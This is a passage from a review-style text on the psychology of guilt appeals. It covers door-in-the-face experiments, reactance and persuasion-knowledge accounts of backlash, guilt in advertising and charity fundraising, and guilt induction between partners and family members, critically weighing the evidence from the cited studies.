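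O'Keefe and Figgé tested their explanation in three experiments, published in 1999. People felt guiltier after refusing a prosocial request than after refusing a non-prosocial one, but agreeing to the second request did not reduce their guilt as predicted. The third experiment suggested that people may comply because they expect to feel less guilty, even if they turn out to be wrong. That expectation could be enough to make the technique work, since people decide before they know how they will feel.

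Terrier, Joule and Marfaing (2011), in *Requester's Acceptance and Non-Acceptance of the Refusal of the Initial Request*, varied how people were likely to feel about refusing while keeping both requests the same. In the corridors of the University of Provence, an experimenter asked women students to help a charity every weekend for at least a year. The experimenter added to one group that it was understandable that some people couldn't accept, told another that it was hard to understand why they couldn't, and made neither remark to a third. Every student in these three groups refused, and the experimenter then asked for help on just one Saturday. A control group heard only the Saturday request. Each group had 42 students.

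| What the student heard | Agreed to one Saturday |
|---|---|
| Small request only | 29% |
| Large request, with refusal excused | 31% |
| Large request, with no remark | 52% |
| Large request, with disapproval of refusal | 74% |

Excusing the refusal almost eliminated the effect, and disapproving of it nearly doubled the gain over the control group. Neither contrast nor a simple version of reciprocal concessions predicts this, because the request shrank from a year of weekends to a single Saturday in every case. In an earlier experiment by Terrier and Joule (2008), people also reported less tension when the asker had excused their refusal.

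Terrier and colleagues draw on Millar's *Effects of a Guilt Induction and Guilt Reduction on Door-in-the-face* (2002) to suggest that differences in guilt could account for the results. But they did not measure guilt, and they acknowledge that self-presentation explains the results equally well. A student who has been excused by the asker has less reason both to feel guilty and to worry about looking selfish. The disapproving remark might also have increased compliance without a prior refusal. Testing this would have required a group that heard the remark and then only the small request.

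The same gap weakens more recent evidence. Gueguen (2024), in *Guilt Cues Enhance the Door-on-the-Face Technique*, asked people in the street to volunteer for a humanitarian organisation every weekend during the winter, and then to buy raffle tickets. After refusing the first request, some people heard a remark about people's altruism, meant to make them feel guilty. They complied more often than people who heard the two requests without the remark, who complied more often than a control group. But the remark may be an ordinary guilt appeal that would have worked without the refusal.

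Telling people they are free to refuse does not necessarily have the same effect as excusing a refusal, since they may still think that refusing would bother the asker. *Door-in-the-Face and But-You-Are-Free* describes two experiments on donations to non-profit organisations, with 120 and 1,292 participants. Some people heard a large request first, some heard a reminder that they were free to decide, and some heard both. All three groups complied more than a control group, and in the larger experiment the combination also raised the average donation.

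*Negative affect related to door-in-the-face strategy* (Martinie, Bordas and Gil, 2024) describes unpleasant feelings after refusing the first request as a relatively unexplored explanation for why the technique works. Researchers have more often measured whether people say yes than how they feel between the two requests.

### Looking uncaring and failing a standard

Self-presentation explains why the requester has to be the same person, since a new requester may not know about the refusal. But the evidence on the size of the first request is mixed. Pendleton and Batson reported results consistent with the idea that refusing a moderate request looks worse than refusing an extreme one. Reeves, Baker and colleagues (1991) did not replicate them, and more recent analyses of concession size point in the opposite direction. The account also implies a weaker effect when the requester cannot see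 who is refusing, yet Guéguen (2003) found that the technique could raise money for charity over the internet.

The social responsibility account has the opposite weakness. If refusing reminds people of their own standards, they should be more willing to help anyone in need, whoever asks. Terrier and colleagues point out that the excused students at the University of Provence are also a problem for this account, because the charity's cause was equally deserving in every group. A defender could reply that the asker's remark changed what the standard seemed to require, since few people believe that a responsible person must give up every weekend for a year.

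The best evidence for the social responsibility explanation comes from Tusing and Dillard's two studies in *The psychological reality of the door-in-the-face it's helping, not bargaining* (2000). In one, 78 people judged how well statements about helping and bargaining applied to door-in-the-face conversations. In the other, 80 people rated how similar such a conversation was to examples of helping and bargaining between friends or strangers. Both groups saw the conversations as more like helping than bargaining. This fits poorly with the reciprocal concessions explanation, which treats the exchange as a negotiation. But people can feel obliged to respond to a concession without calling the conversation bargaining, and the participants were judging other people's conversations, not deciding whether to comply.

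Turner, Tamborini and colleagues (2007) varied the size of the first request and whether a friend or a stranger made it. People saw a door-in-the-face request as an occasion to help when it came from a friend and as a negotiation when it came from a stranger. The compliance results mostly fitted reciprocal concessions, but people's reported thoughts and feelings fitted less clearly. Tusing and Dillard's conclusion may therefore not hold for people who receive the request themselves, especially from strangers, who made the requests in most of the classic experiments.

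### Can guilt and reciprocity be separated?

Two of the experiments come close to testing guilt and concessions separately. In one, a different person made the second request, so people might still feel guilty about refusing a good cause, but the new asker had conceded nothing. In the other, the same asker made a concession but excused the refusal, which gave people less reason to feel guilty. The technique failed in both experiments, so it may need both guilt and a concession.

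However, supporters of either account can explain both failures. If guilty people make amends only to those they have wronged, as they did in Cryder and colleagues' experiments, guilt gives them no reason to help a new requester. Supporters of reciprocity can say that an asker who expects a refusal does not seem to give up much by accepting it.

Guilt and obligation are also hard to measure separately. In the experiment by Turner, Tamborini and colleagues, ratings of the two correlated at .66, so they shared about 44% of their variation. The researchers concluded that the feelings were distinct, but one measure of how well the data fitted this conclusion was poor by the usual standards. Bell, Abrahams and colleagues (1996) found that the technique did not increase feelings of obligation overall. Goei found much the same for gifts.

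The accounts are partly compatible, because guilt can motivate people to follow the norm of reciprocity. If the sister gives up her request for a week and her brother believes he should now meet her halfway, he may agree to Saturday because he would feel guilty if he didn't. An experimenter who measured his guilt then would find evidence for both explanations.

The guilt and reciprocity explanations differ about when the guilt begins and what it concerns. O'Keefe and Figgé's guilt explanation requires the brother to feel guilty as soon as he refuses the week, before his sister has conceded anything. In the reciprocity explanation, the pressure comes from her concession, so he need not feel bad until she asks for Saturday. O'Keefe and Figgé found that people feel guilty after refusing a prosocial request, which supports the first part of their explanation but not the claim that this guilt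 causes compliance. A better test would measure guilt between the two requests and then vary whether the second looks like a concession. If guilt about the first refusal is enough, the requester should also succeed with a small request that they had planned to make anyway and that does not replace the large one.

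## What happens when people notice the pressure

The woman who is moving house reminds her brother of everything she has done for him. If he has heard that line before, he may think "she always does this" and refuse, or he may think it and help her on Saturday anyway, in a bad mood. Psychologists have two main explanations for why people resist this kind of pressure. The two are easy to confuse because one remark can set off both processes.

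### Threatened freedoms and recognised tactics

Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance in 1966. According to this theory, when someone threatens a freedom people believe they have, such as spending Saturday as they like, they want to protect it. This desire is stronger if the freedom is important or the threat is severe. They can restore the freedom directly, by doing the opposite of what the other person wants, or indirectly, by disparaging that person. Researchers usually measure reactance as a mixture of anger and critical thoughts about the message. A guilt appeal threatens people's freedom to refuse because, although they can still say no, they will feel bad if they do.

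In Marian Friestad and Peter Wright's persuasion knowledge model (1994), people may draw on what they know about the topic, about whoever is trying to persuade them, and about persuasion itself, including common motives and tactics. A remark's meaning changes for people once they recognise it as a tactic, as when a shopper realises that a compliment is meant to sell a coat. But people use this knowledge to pursue their own goals, so a shopper who wants the coat may recognise the tactic and still buy it.

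Reactance can occur when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. *Just do it! Why committed consumers react negatively to assertive ads* (Zemack-Rugar, Moore and Fitzsimons, 2017) lists empty shelves among the things that provoke it. When a shop runs out of a product, customers lose a choice, but there is no tactic for them to recognise. Conversely, someone who finds a free pen in a charity's letter may know why it is there without feeling that anyone has threatened their freedom, and they can easily throw it away. They may still think less of the charity, or admire its cunning.

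A selfish motive and a lost choice often occur together. *The Dynamic Reactance Interaction* describes an experiment in which participants played doctors or patients, and some of the patients dealt with a doctor who had a vested interest in the treatment. Patients reported the most reactance when the doctor imposed a long-acting medication, and they also came to find that treatment less attractive. The combination of role and vested interest accounted for about 11% of the variation in reactance and 23% of the variation in aggressive intentions. Both theories can explain these patients' anger.

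### Strong and blatant appeals

Coulter and Pinto (1995), in *Guilt Appeals in Advertising*, tested mild, moderate and strong guilt appeals on 60 working mothers. One product was dental floss. According to *A Theory of Guilt Appeals*, the advert linked children's dental problems to mothers who neglected their teeth, and told readers not to let their families down. The moderate appeals made the women feel guiltier than the mild or strong ones.

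Only guilt peaked at the moderate appeal in this study. The women's attitudes to the adverts and brands, and their views of the companies' motives, got steadily worse as the appeals got stronger, and anger helped to explain the decline. An advertiser who moved from a mild appeal to a moderate one would therefore have made the women feel guiltier but think less of the brand. Purchase intentions depended on both the strength of the appeal and anger. Researchers often cite the study as evidence that moderate guilt persuades best, which isn't quite what it found. Sixty women are also too few to locate a peak with any confidence, and Turner and Rains found no such curve across 26 comparisons.

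The women may have felt less guilty about the strong appeals because they thought the advertisers were manipulating them. Researchers call this judgement inferred manipulative intent, which involves both noticing a tactic and believing it is unfair. In *Enhancing or disrupting guilt*, Cotte, Coulter and Moore (2005) found that credible adverts that were not obviously manipulative made people feel guilty and left them with favourable attitudes. People who inferred manipulative intent did not feel guilty, and they thought worse of both the advert and its sponsor.

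People can also doubt the sponsor's sincerity, as the British consumers who watched harsh videos about child hunger did. In *How intensity of cause-related marketing guilt appeals influences consumers*, Singh, Crisafulli and Quamina also report that milder adverts reduced these doubts and encouraged people to identify with the brand. The suspicion reflects persuasion knowledge more than a perceived threat to freedom, since viewers were questioning why a company would show them starving children.

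One experiment tried to trace both processes in 240 American high-school students, who received messages about taking school seriously with a low, moderate or high level of guilt. Guilt was linked to anger directly, and to critical thoughts through the students' awareness that the message was using guilt to persuade them. Students who reacted in these ways agreed less with the message, and those who felt guiltier were less positive about taking school seriously. If this is right, people can get angry at a guilt appeal without first recognising the tactic, but they need to recognise it before they start arguing with the appeal. However, the order of these steps comes from a statistical model, and anger could just as well have prompted students to look for a tactic.

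Resistance also depends on how the message presents the remedy. Graton, Ric and Gonzalez ran four experiments on guilt and environmental behaviour for *Reparation or reactance?* (2015). Guilt unrelated to the environment made participants behave in a more environmentally friendly way only if someone suggested how they could make amends. The effect reversed when the person who had made them feel guilty offered the remedy blatantly. *A Theory of Guilt Appeals* gives an example of an explicit instruction from this research: "it is necessary to mobilize to save the planet!"

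Graton's doctoral thesis, *De la culpabilisation à la réparation* (2016), helps explain why guilty people need a suggestion. Across 12 experiments, guilt drew people's attention to ways of making amends but did not make such ideas come to mind more easily. So guilty people may take up a remedy they happen to see, even if they could not think of one themselves.

Graton and colleagues interpret the reversal after a blatant offer as reactance. It could equally be persuasion knowledge, because someone who makes people feel guilty and then immediately offers a way to relieve the guilt has revealed a motive. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having a stranger give the same blunt instruction. People should resist the stranger too if the instruction threatens their freedom, but should be more willing to comply if their resistance comes from seeing through a tactic.

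### Orders from a favourite brand

Zemack-Rugar and colleagues studied the guilt that people expect to feel if they ignore an assertive advert, meaning one that gives a direct instruction such as "Buy now!" In the ten American magazines with the largest circulations, 72% of adverts contained at least one instruction. The researchers expected customers who were strongly committed to a brand to feel guilty about ignoring its instructions and to resent the pressure.

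In the first experiment, 162 people each named a clothing brand they were either committed or not committed to, then saw an advert with that brand's name in it. The table shows how much they liked the advert, on average, on a seven-point scale.

| | Committed customers | Uncommitted customers |
|---|---|---|
| Advert with "Buy now!" | 3.48 | 4.24 |
| Advert without an instruction | 4.37 | 4.46 |

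The instruction put off committed customers but made little difference to the others. In a follow-up, 84 students could each allocate up to $25 to the brand as a gift card. Committed customers allocated $13.91 after an ordinary advert and $7.37 after one that added "Visit us!" The effect size was about d = 0.7, although each group had only about 20 people. Uncommitted customers allocated $4.79 and $5.96, a difference that could be due to chance.

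Adding "please" to an order did not make committed customers like the brand more. Among 219 of them, average liking was 5.04 after "Buy now!" and 4.92 after "Please buy now!", compared with 5.62 after both "Now is a good time to buy!" and an advert with no such line. The company wanted to sell clothes in all four adverts, but only the two that gave an order lowered liking. Committed customers were also no more likely to wonder why the brand was asking them to do something after an order than after the other adverts. Both results favour reactance over persuasion knowledge as the explanation.

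The evidence that guilt caused the reaction is weaker. The third experiment measured it directly, asking 115 people whether they would feel bad if they ignored an advert for snack bars that told them to "Like us on Facebook" and "Follow us on Twitter". Committed customers expected to feel guiltier, people who expected more guilt felt more pressure, and people who felt more pressure liked the advert less. Multiplying the three steps gives the size of this route:

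0.36 × 0.72 × −0.29 ≈ −0.08

Committed customers rated the advert 0.57 points lower than the others. If the researchers coded the two groups as 0 and 1, as is usual, guilt and pressure account for only about an eighth of that gap. The confidence interval for the indirect effect through guilt and pressure, from −0.218 to −0.003, barely excludes zero, and the result became marginal when the researchers did not adjust for how often people bought the brand.

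A later experiment varied what customers would feel guilty about by comparing "Buy now!" with "Buy from us!" The reasoning was that committed customers would find disloyalty harder to excuse than bad timing. Their average liking for the brand was 5.80 after an advert with no instruction, 5.32 after "Buy now!" and 4.73 after "Buy from us!" This is the predicted order, but "Buy from us!" may also sound more like a demand.

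Zemack-Rugar and colleagues argue that guilt makes people more likely to comply with another person, because they want to repair the relationship, but less likely to comply with a brand. In their view, customers know at some level that a company wants their money, so they see its use of guilt as a commercial tactic. This is plausible, but the experiments did not include a human partner who gave the same orders.

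### What makes people notice

Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani (2000) found that shoppers' suspicion of a salesperson depends on how easily an ulterior motive comes to mind and whether the shopper has attention to spare. Flattery before a purchase brings the motive to mind more readily than the same flattery afterwards. Even shoppers with a lot on their minds became suspicious when the motive was easy to think of. When it was less obvious, people busy dealing with the salesperson found them more sincere than observers did.

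A person under pressure is often less able to notice it than a bystander. While a man is on the phone with his sister, trying to follow what she is saying and work out how to answer, his wife can hear from across the room that he is being pressured. Written appeals give people more time to notice the pressure, which may be one reason why strong guilt appeals do badly in writing. The motive also matters. A drug company that tells parents to protect their daughters has an obvious commercial motive, while most people find it harder to think of a selfish motive for a children's hospital.

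Guilt might make people either more or less likely to notice the pressure. A guilty person may be too preoccupied to think about anyone's motives. *A Theory of Guilt Appeals* suggests instead that guilt makes people alert to opportunities to make amends, and that this alertness leads them to notice the manipulation when a message pushes such an opportunity too hard. No experiment described here has tested the two ideas against each other.

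People also seem to notice a tactic when it criticises their character, as they did with the adverts for tests for sexually transmitted diseases that Scientific American describes. *Shame-Free Guilt Appeals* (Turner, Paquin and Boudewyns, 2013), which reports that experiment, also found that people who felt more ashamed tended to be angrier and to see more manipulation, but people who felt guiltier did not. This suggests that some of the backlash against guilt appeals is a reaction to shame, which a badly worded guilt appeal can easily cause. In the high-school experiment, however, guilt and anger rose together. The audience may explain the difference, since teenagers presumably hear from adults quite often that they should take school seriously, and may take it as a criticism of themselves however the message is worded.

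Asking for less can make a message feel less coercive. In an experiment with 341 adults, all the messages described how climate change harms wild animals, but some recommended smaller actions than others. The smaller recommendations made people more confident that they could act and seemed less threatening to their freedom. People who felt less threatened expected to feel guiltier if they did nothing, and were more willing to act. So guilt doesn't always rise with reactance, the resistance people feel when their freedom seems threatened, and reducing the pressure in a message can increase guilt.

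According to Washington State University's account, Peng advises using guilt implicitly, without telling people outright that they are responsible for others' suffering. This may well be more effective. If so, the most effective appeals could be the ones people are least likely to recognise.

### Four reactions that go by the name of backlash

Writers on guilt appeals often use "backlash" or "backfire" for several different reactions. These reactions have different consequences for the person who made the appeal, and researchers need different measures to detect them.

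| Reaction | What the brother might do | What a study has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Less guilt | Decide that his sister is exaggerating, and stop feeling bad | Guilt |
| Guilt with anger | Feel bad about the boxes and cross that she brought up the hospital | Guilt and anger separately |
| Refusal | Keep his plans | What he does |
| Compliance followed by resentment or avoidance | Carry the boxes, then stop answering her calls | How he feels and behaves later |

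In the study by Cotte and colleagues, people who inferred manipulative intent felt less guilt. The high-school students felt both guilt and anger. Neither reaction necessarily leads to refusal. Someone who stops feeling guilty may still give because the cause is good, and an angry person may give in to end the conversation. Many of the studies above measured attitudes or intentions, so they are better evidence that people dislike strong appeals than that people refuse them. Even the gift-card experiment did not record compliance with the advert's request, which was to visit the brand, not to give it money.

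People can also refuse without noticing any pressure. Agrawal and Duhachek (2010), in *Emotional Compatibility and the Effectiveness of Antidrinking Messages*, showed anti-drinking adverts to people who already felt guilt or shame for some other reason. Adverts that induced the same emotion were less effective. The researchers' explanation is that people wanted to reduce the feeling, so they played down the idea that their own drinking could cause the harm shown. According to Drug and Alcohol Findings' *Effectiveness Bank Bulletin* (2013), students in this position intended to drink more and did drink more. People may reject a guilt appeal because it is too uncomfortable to accept, without feeling bullied or seeing through a tactic, so an increase in the behaviour it was meant to prevent isn't proof of reactance.

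Compliance followed by resentment or avoidance is the hardest reaction to detect, because most experiments end soon after people agree or refuse. A study that measured only whether the brother helped on Saturday would count his help as a success, even if he then avoided his sister until Christmas. In the gift-card experiment, committed customers still allocated slightly more to the brand than uncommitted customers did after the assertive advert ($7.37 against $5.96), so a company that compared only those two figures might not realise that it had annoyed its best customers. Resentment is easier to study in couples because they go on living together afterwards.

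A charity that writes to the same donors every year has reason to worry that they will notice the pressure. The International Centre for Behavioural Business Research's *Guilt Appeal and Charitable Giving* states that fundraisers have to win support without putting unwelcome pressure on donors. An appeal that raises more money can still be a poor choice if it makes people throw the next envelope away unopened.

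### Seeing through a tactic and still giving in

Hibbert, Smith and colleagues (2007), in *Guilt appeals*, tested whether recognising a guilt appeal protects people from it. They surveyed people who had given to charity before. The respondents looked at a charity advert and reported how guilty it made them feel, how manipulative it seemed and whether they intended to donate.

Some of the results fit the assumption. People who thought the advert was manipulative, or who were sceptical of advertising in general, felt less guilty. People who liked and trusted the charity felt guiltier. Guiltier people were more willing to donate, so by reducing guilt, suspicion should have reduced donations. But once Hibbert and colleagues allowed for guilt, people who saw more manipulation were more willing to donate, not less. The overall relationship between suspicion and donating is the sum of these two:

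overall relationship = (suspicion and guilt × guilt and donating) + direct relationship

The first part is negative and the second is positive, so they at least partly cancel out.

The direct relationship could have several explanations. Regular donors may know a lot about charity advertising and think its tricks are a fair way to raise money for a good cause. A harrowing photograph may strike people as manipulative but also make them feel pity, which would increase donations without increasing guilt. The survey can't distinguish these possibilities, and it doesn't prove that suspicion makes anyone more generous. It also measured intentions rather than actual donations, and people who had never given to charity might have reacted differently.

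*An exploratory study of existential guilt appeals in charitable advertisements* used a television advert to test whether guilt has less influence on people who think an advert is manipulative. It found that believing the advert was manipulative did not change the relationship between guilt and the intention to donate. Together with the results of Hibbert and colleagues, this suggests that suspicion may stop some people from feeling guilty, but gives little protection to those who feel guilty anyway. However, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none, and both studies relied on what people said they would do.

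Evidence about behaviour comes from studies of other kinds of pressure. Malmendier and Schmidt's decision makers mostly favoured the producer even though they knew what the gift was for, but giving in cost them nothing. Students in the experiment by Terrier and colleagues had more to lose, because they were asked to give up a Saturday, and those who heard an openly disapproving remark were the most likely to agree. Nobody asked the students whether they had noticed the tactic, but many of them probably had.

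The setting may explain why that result seems to contradict the finding that blatant appeals backfire. People who dislike an advert can turn the page without the company ever knowing. The students had to refuse a second time, face to face with someone who had just disapproved of their first refusal, and recognising the pressure would not have made that less awkward.

Noticing a tactic also does not remove the reason for feeling guilty. It gives people grounds to doubt the other person's claims, which helps if those claims are false or exaggerated. But many guilt appeals draw attention to something true. A donor may realise that a charity chose its photograph to upset people, and the child in it will still be hungry. The brother may be certain that his sister mentioned the hospital appointments only to get her way, but she did drive him to them, and if he stays at home on Saturday she will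 have to carry the boxes alone.

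## Guilt between partners, friends and family

A charity can show the brother a hungry child, but his sister has driven him to hospital and will see him at Christmas, so she can say most of what she says to him where a charity could not. People seem to use guilt mainly on those they know well. Ent and Baumeister describe a 1995 study in which Baumeister, Stillwell and Heatherton asked some people to write about a time they had made someone feel guilty, and others about a time someone had made them feel guilty. Of more than 100 accounts, 93% concerned a close relationship and only one concerned a stranger.

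A year earlier, the same three psychologists had argued in *Guilt: An Interpersonal Approach* (Baumeister, Stillwell and Heatherton, 1994) that guilt comes from how people treat each other and varies with the kind of relationship they have. In their view, guilt is strongest and most common between people who expect to look after each other's welfare. It encourages them to treat each other well and even out unfair differences, lets the less powerful partner get their way, and moves distress from one person to the other.

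The claim that guilt gives the less powerful partner influence matters most for compliance. Suppose a retired father wants his daughter to visit more often. He can't order her to, and he has nothing to offer that she needs. But he can tell her that the house has been very quiet, and if she cares about him, she may come on Sunday. Powerful people can use guilt too. *How to make someone feel guilty* (Miceli, 1992) describes it as a particularly effective way to exercise power over others in personal relationships, and a parent who controls a teenager's pocket money can also complain about ingratitude. Guilt probably matters more to the weaker partner, though, because the stronger one has other options.

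Guilt also doesn't depend on the other person being there. Ent and Baumeister describe research that sampled people's feelings over the course of their days and found they were no more likely to feel guilty in company than alone. People felt some guilt, usually mild, about 13% of the time they were awake, but close to 40% of the time when they were thinking about themselves in relation to others. Someone who agrees to give blood may feel fine once the collector has gone, but the daughter can think about her father's quiet house all week. This could make promises to family last longer than promises to strangers.

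### Needs and debts

Clark and Mills (1979) introduced the idea of a communal relationship in *Interpersonal attraction in exchange and communal relationships*. In a communal relationship, it is appropriate to give someone a benefit because they need it, whereas in an exchange relationship the appropriate reason is having received one. Colleagues who swap shifts usually have an exchange relationship, while most people expect a family to be communal. The distinction concerns the reason for giving, so people in an exchange relationship can still be generous and fond of each other.

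The same request can mean different things in exchange and communal relationships. In *Reactions to a Request for a Benefit in Communal and Exchange Relationships*, a 1977 dissertation that Mills supervised, Clark proposed that people who expect an exchange relationship will like someone who has helped them more if that person asks for something in return. A colleague who covers a shift and later asks for the same favour gives the other person a chance to repay it, but a sister who asks for repayment may seem to have been keeping track of what she was owed.

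A sister who tells her brother "After all I've done for you" may mean that she helped him when he needed her, and that now she needs him. The phrase sounds like a demand for repayment, which seems out of place between siblings, but she may be mentioning her past help to remind him how they treat each other. This might explain why people in close relationships so often list their sacrifices even though they aren't supposed to keep accounts. It also fits the finding, from research on favours, that obligation helps to explain compliance between strangers but not between friends.

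### From hurt to compliance

Guilt induction starts when one person shows that they are hurt. In *The causes, phenomenology, and consequences of hurt feelings*, 164 people described a time when someone had hurt their feelings or they had hurt someone else's. People were hurt by events that suggested the other person did not value the relationship much, and the more rejected they felt, the more distressed they were. The person who hurt them was usually someone they knew well.

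The other person then has to see the hurt as their own doing. Ent and Baumeister report that people most often induce guilt because someone close to them is not giving them enough time or attention. A charge of neglect is hard to rebut because there is no clear standard for how much attention is enough. The daughter could always have spent one more evening with her father, however often she visited.

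At this point distress passes from one person to the other. The daughter was in a good mood before the call and now feels bad. Her father may feel better, because her guilt suggests that she cares about him. But he may not notice her guilt. Teneva (2019), in *The Impact of Guilt on Interpersonal Relationships*, asked both members of pairs about an incident in which one had expressed guilt to the other. The two did not agree about how far the guilty person had admitted wrongdoing or shown a wish to repair the damage. A father who misses the signs might keep trying to make his daughter feel guilty when she already feels awful.

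When a daughter complies by visiting her father, the visit relieves her guilt and his loneliness, so both have a reason to do the same thing next time.

Guilt induction like this is hard to tell apart from an honest complaint because nobody has to say anything false. The house is quiet, the father is lonely, and his daughter hasn't visited for a month, and all of that stays true even if she recognizes his motive. "I was on my own all weekend" can be news, an attempt to get a visit, or both, and the father himself may not be sure which he intended.

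The sequence requires concern for the other person. A passenger who overheard the father's call on a bus would learn the same facts and might feel sorry for him, but would have no reason to feel guilty.

Concern can produce guilt even when the accusation is wrong. In *Guilt in Response to Blame from Others*, Parkinson and Illingworth asked 30 students to keep a diary for two weeks and record every time someone close to them blamed them. Twenty-five recorded both blame they thought was fair and blame they thought was unfair. On a scale from 1 to 9, their guilt averaged 5.64 when they thought the blame was fair and 3.44 when they thought it was unfair. Six of the 25 were above the midpoint even when they thought the blame was unfair.

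In a second study, 14 students recalled a time when someone close had wrongly blamed them. Their guilt was weakly related to how responsible they felt (r = .14) but strongly related to how much they wanted to make amends (r = .76). This supports the idea that guilt is partly about protecting the relationship. However, Parkinson and Illingworth acknowledge that wanting to make amends may be a result of guilt, not a cause. The samples in both this study and the next are also very small. Among the 22 students in their third study, guilt averaged 6.33 out of 10 when students had blamed themselves and 1.17 when they hadn't, so a person's own sense of fault matters far more than anyone else's accusation.

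### What people say to make each other feel guilty

Vangelisti and colleagues based their list of twelve guilt-inducing techniques on people's descriptions of how they made others feel guilty. The table shows the five most common, with invented examples.

| Move | Example |
|---|---|
| Reminding someone of their obligation to the relationship | "We promised we'd always make time for each other." |
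| Listing one's sacrifices for them | "I gave up my mornings all winter to drive you to hospital." |
| Reminding them of the responsibilities of their role | "You're her father. She shouldn't have to ask." |
| Comparing them with someone else | "Your cousin rings his mother every Sunday." |
| Questioning them | "Did you even remember it was my birthday?" |

Strangers can't easily appeal to an obligation to the relationship or list their sacrifices, because both depend on a shared history, but they can use the other tactics. In an advert for its HPV vaccine, Merck questioned parents it had never met and relied on their beliefs about what a parent should do.

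A second study confirmed that the list applied more generally and found that people were more likely to use guilt in more intimate relationships. People also ask more of those they are close to, so this doesn't prove that guilt works better in those relationships. Participants believed that others were more likely to use guilt than they were. Since they can't all be right, surveys that ask people about their own behaviour probably underestimate how often they use guilt.

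The third study used multidimensional scaling, a method that arranges items on a map so that similar ones lie close together. One of the three dimensions separated attempts to induce guilt over something a person did from attempts to induce guilt over something they failed to do. Complaints of neglect belong to the second group, which may be why they are so common between people who have done each other no obvious wrong. In the fourth study, the researchers developed a questionnaire about how readily people use guilt, how easily it comes to them, and how susceptible they are when others use it.

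The typology covers only conversation, but Miceli also allows for non-communicative strategies. In some families, a sister can probably influence her brother more by silently carrying a heavy box past him than by mentioning the hospital.

### What it costs

Baumeister, Stillwell and Heatherton concluded from their 1995 study that making people feel guilty is effective but has drawbacks. The evidence that it is effective comes from people's recollections. Of those who wrote about feeling guilty, some 40% said they had learned a lesson and over 20% said they had changed their behaviour. The study had no comparison group, so there is no way to know how many would have changed if the other person had simply asked.

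Over a third of the people who wrote about being made to feel guilty mentioned some resentment. Only 2% of those who wrote about making someone else feel guilty said that the other person seemed resentful. The two groups wrote a little over 100 accounts in total, so 2% is probably one person. They also described different incidents, and some of the gap may exist because people chose to write about occasions that had gone well for them. But the gap is large, and it suggests that people who make others feel guilty are often unaware of the resentment this causes. Some of them also felt guilty about having done it.

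This kind of resentment is easy to hide from someone who has just got what they wanted. If the daughter visits on Sunday and is pleasant over lunch, her father has good reason to think his remark about the house did no harm.

Some people have more reason than others to induce guilt despite its drawbacks. Teneva cites research by Overall, Girme and colleagues (2014) on romantic partners high in attachment anxiety, who worry about rejection and need a lot of reassurance that their partner loves them. In the first of two studies, anxious people felt more hurt than others on days when their partner criticised them or the couple argued. They exaggerated their hurt to make their partner feel guilty. Their partners saw the hurt as more intense and felt guiltier.

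In the second study, researchers observed couples discussing a conflict. Independent coders judged that anxious people did more to make their partners feel guilty, and their partners felt guiltier as a result.

When their partners felt guiltier, anxious people had a steadier sense of their partners' commitment and a more positive view of the relationship. Guiltier partners had the opposite effect on people low in anxiety. But the partners of anxious people became significantly less satisfied. The reassurance could keep anxious people inducing guilt for a long time, especially if they didn't notice their partners' dissatisfaction. The order of events is uncertain, however, because a partner who is already losing interest will also give an anxious person more to be hurt about.

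Guilt also works less well on some partners. *Attachment insecurity and inducing guilt to produce desired change in romantic partners* reports three studies of couples in which one person wanted the other to change. Anxious people again relied more on guilt. But partners high in attachment avoidance, who were uncomfortable with closeness and dependence, said these attempts were less successful, and over time they reported less motivation to change. The interpersonal theory predicts this, because guilt depends on concern for the other person, and people who keep their distance have less of it. Reactance would also explain it, since people who value their independence highly have more reason to resist pressure that threatens it.

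### Does closeness make guilt stronger?

*Guilt and Social Influence* says that guilt is well suited to exploitation partly because people who matter to us can make us feel it. This is surely true, but it is a different claim from saying we feel guiltier towards them than towards a stranger in the same situation.

The 1995 accounts support the first claim much better than the second. People spend more time with friends and family than with strangers, ask more of them, and remember more of what happened between them, so strangers would probably have been rare in stories about laughter too.

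Erlandsson, Jungstrand and Västfjäll (2016) provide more direct evidence in *Anticipated Guilt for Not Helping and Anticipated Warm Glow for Helping*. They asked people to imagine that someone needed help and to predict how they would feel. Participants expected to feel much guiltier about refusing someone close to them than someone more distant. However, the same participants rated both cases, so they could see what had changed and may have answered as they thought a decent person should. They also expected a warm glow mainly from doing more than they had to. If that is right, helping one's family may bring relief more often than pleasure.

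Experiments offer less support. In *When guilt works*, messages about someone close to the reader had nearly the same effect as messages about strangers. Boster and colleagues found no moderators, though neither review tested closeness directly.

*The social function of the feeling and expression of guilt* describes a cooperative game played by people in real relationships. Each pair had three minutes to carry a marble on a wobbly device from one end of a table to the other, and lost money each time they dropped it. Afterwards the experimenters told one member of each pair that their poor coordination had cost the pair £5, and let that member divide the remaining £15. Players who felt guiltier gave more, however close the friendship.

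These players gave away about £9 on average. The experimenters also told some of them that their partner blamed them and thought an equal split would be unfair. Although this is close to an attempt to induce guilt, players who heard it gave only about 5p more than those who didn't, with a margin of error of about 70p either way.

The experiment is not a strong test of closeness because only 36 of the 218 participants, about 18 of the 109 pairs, had signed up alone and played with a stranger. The accusation may also have added little guilt because these players already had reason to blame themselves. That would fit Parkinson and Illingworth's third study, in which blame from someone else increased guilt only when people did not blame themselves.

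The theory and the experiments may differ because of who makes the request. In an ordinary guilt appeal, an organisation tells readers about a victim, and researchers classify the message by how close the victim is to the reader. An advert about infecting one's partner counts as a message about a close relationship, but the partner didn't write it and won't know whether the reader ignored it. When the father rings his daughter, he is the person suffering, the person asking and the person she will have to face if she refuses. Experiments on messages separate these roles, so they may remove most of what makes close relationships different.

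Another possibility is that closeness gives people more opportunities to use guilt without making each attempt more powerful. Suppose a remark that induces guilt raises the chance of agreement from 30% to 40%, whoever makes it. A charity that writes once a year gains one extra donation from every ten people on its list. A sister who asks every week gains about five extra favours a year from a single brother. An experiment with one request would show no difference between them, even though the sister has far more influence over him. The example leaves out her knowledge of which remarks have worked on him before. It also assumes that he doesn't get used to them, and a brother who thinks "she always does this" may be doing so.

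Guilt may also increase compliance less between friends. If someone would help a friend nine times out of ten anyway, a remark that makes them feel guilty can add very little, however bad they feel.

On present evidence, guilt is clearly more common in close relationships, but it is much less certain that the same remark produces more guilt or more compliance there. Researchers could test this by having friends and strangers make the same request, with and without a remark meant to induce guilt. The favour should be large enough that many friends would refuse it. If the interpersonal theory is right, the remark should increase compliance more when it comes from a friend. If closeness only provides more opportunities to induce guilt, the remark should increase compliance by about the same amount for friends and strangers, and the difference would appear only over months of requests.

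## Whether people feel guilt and obligation towards machines

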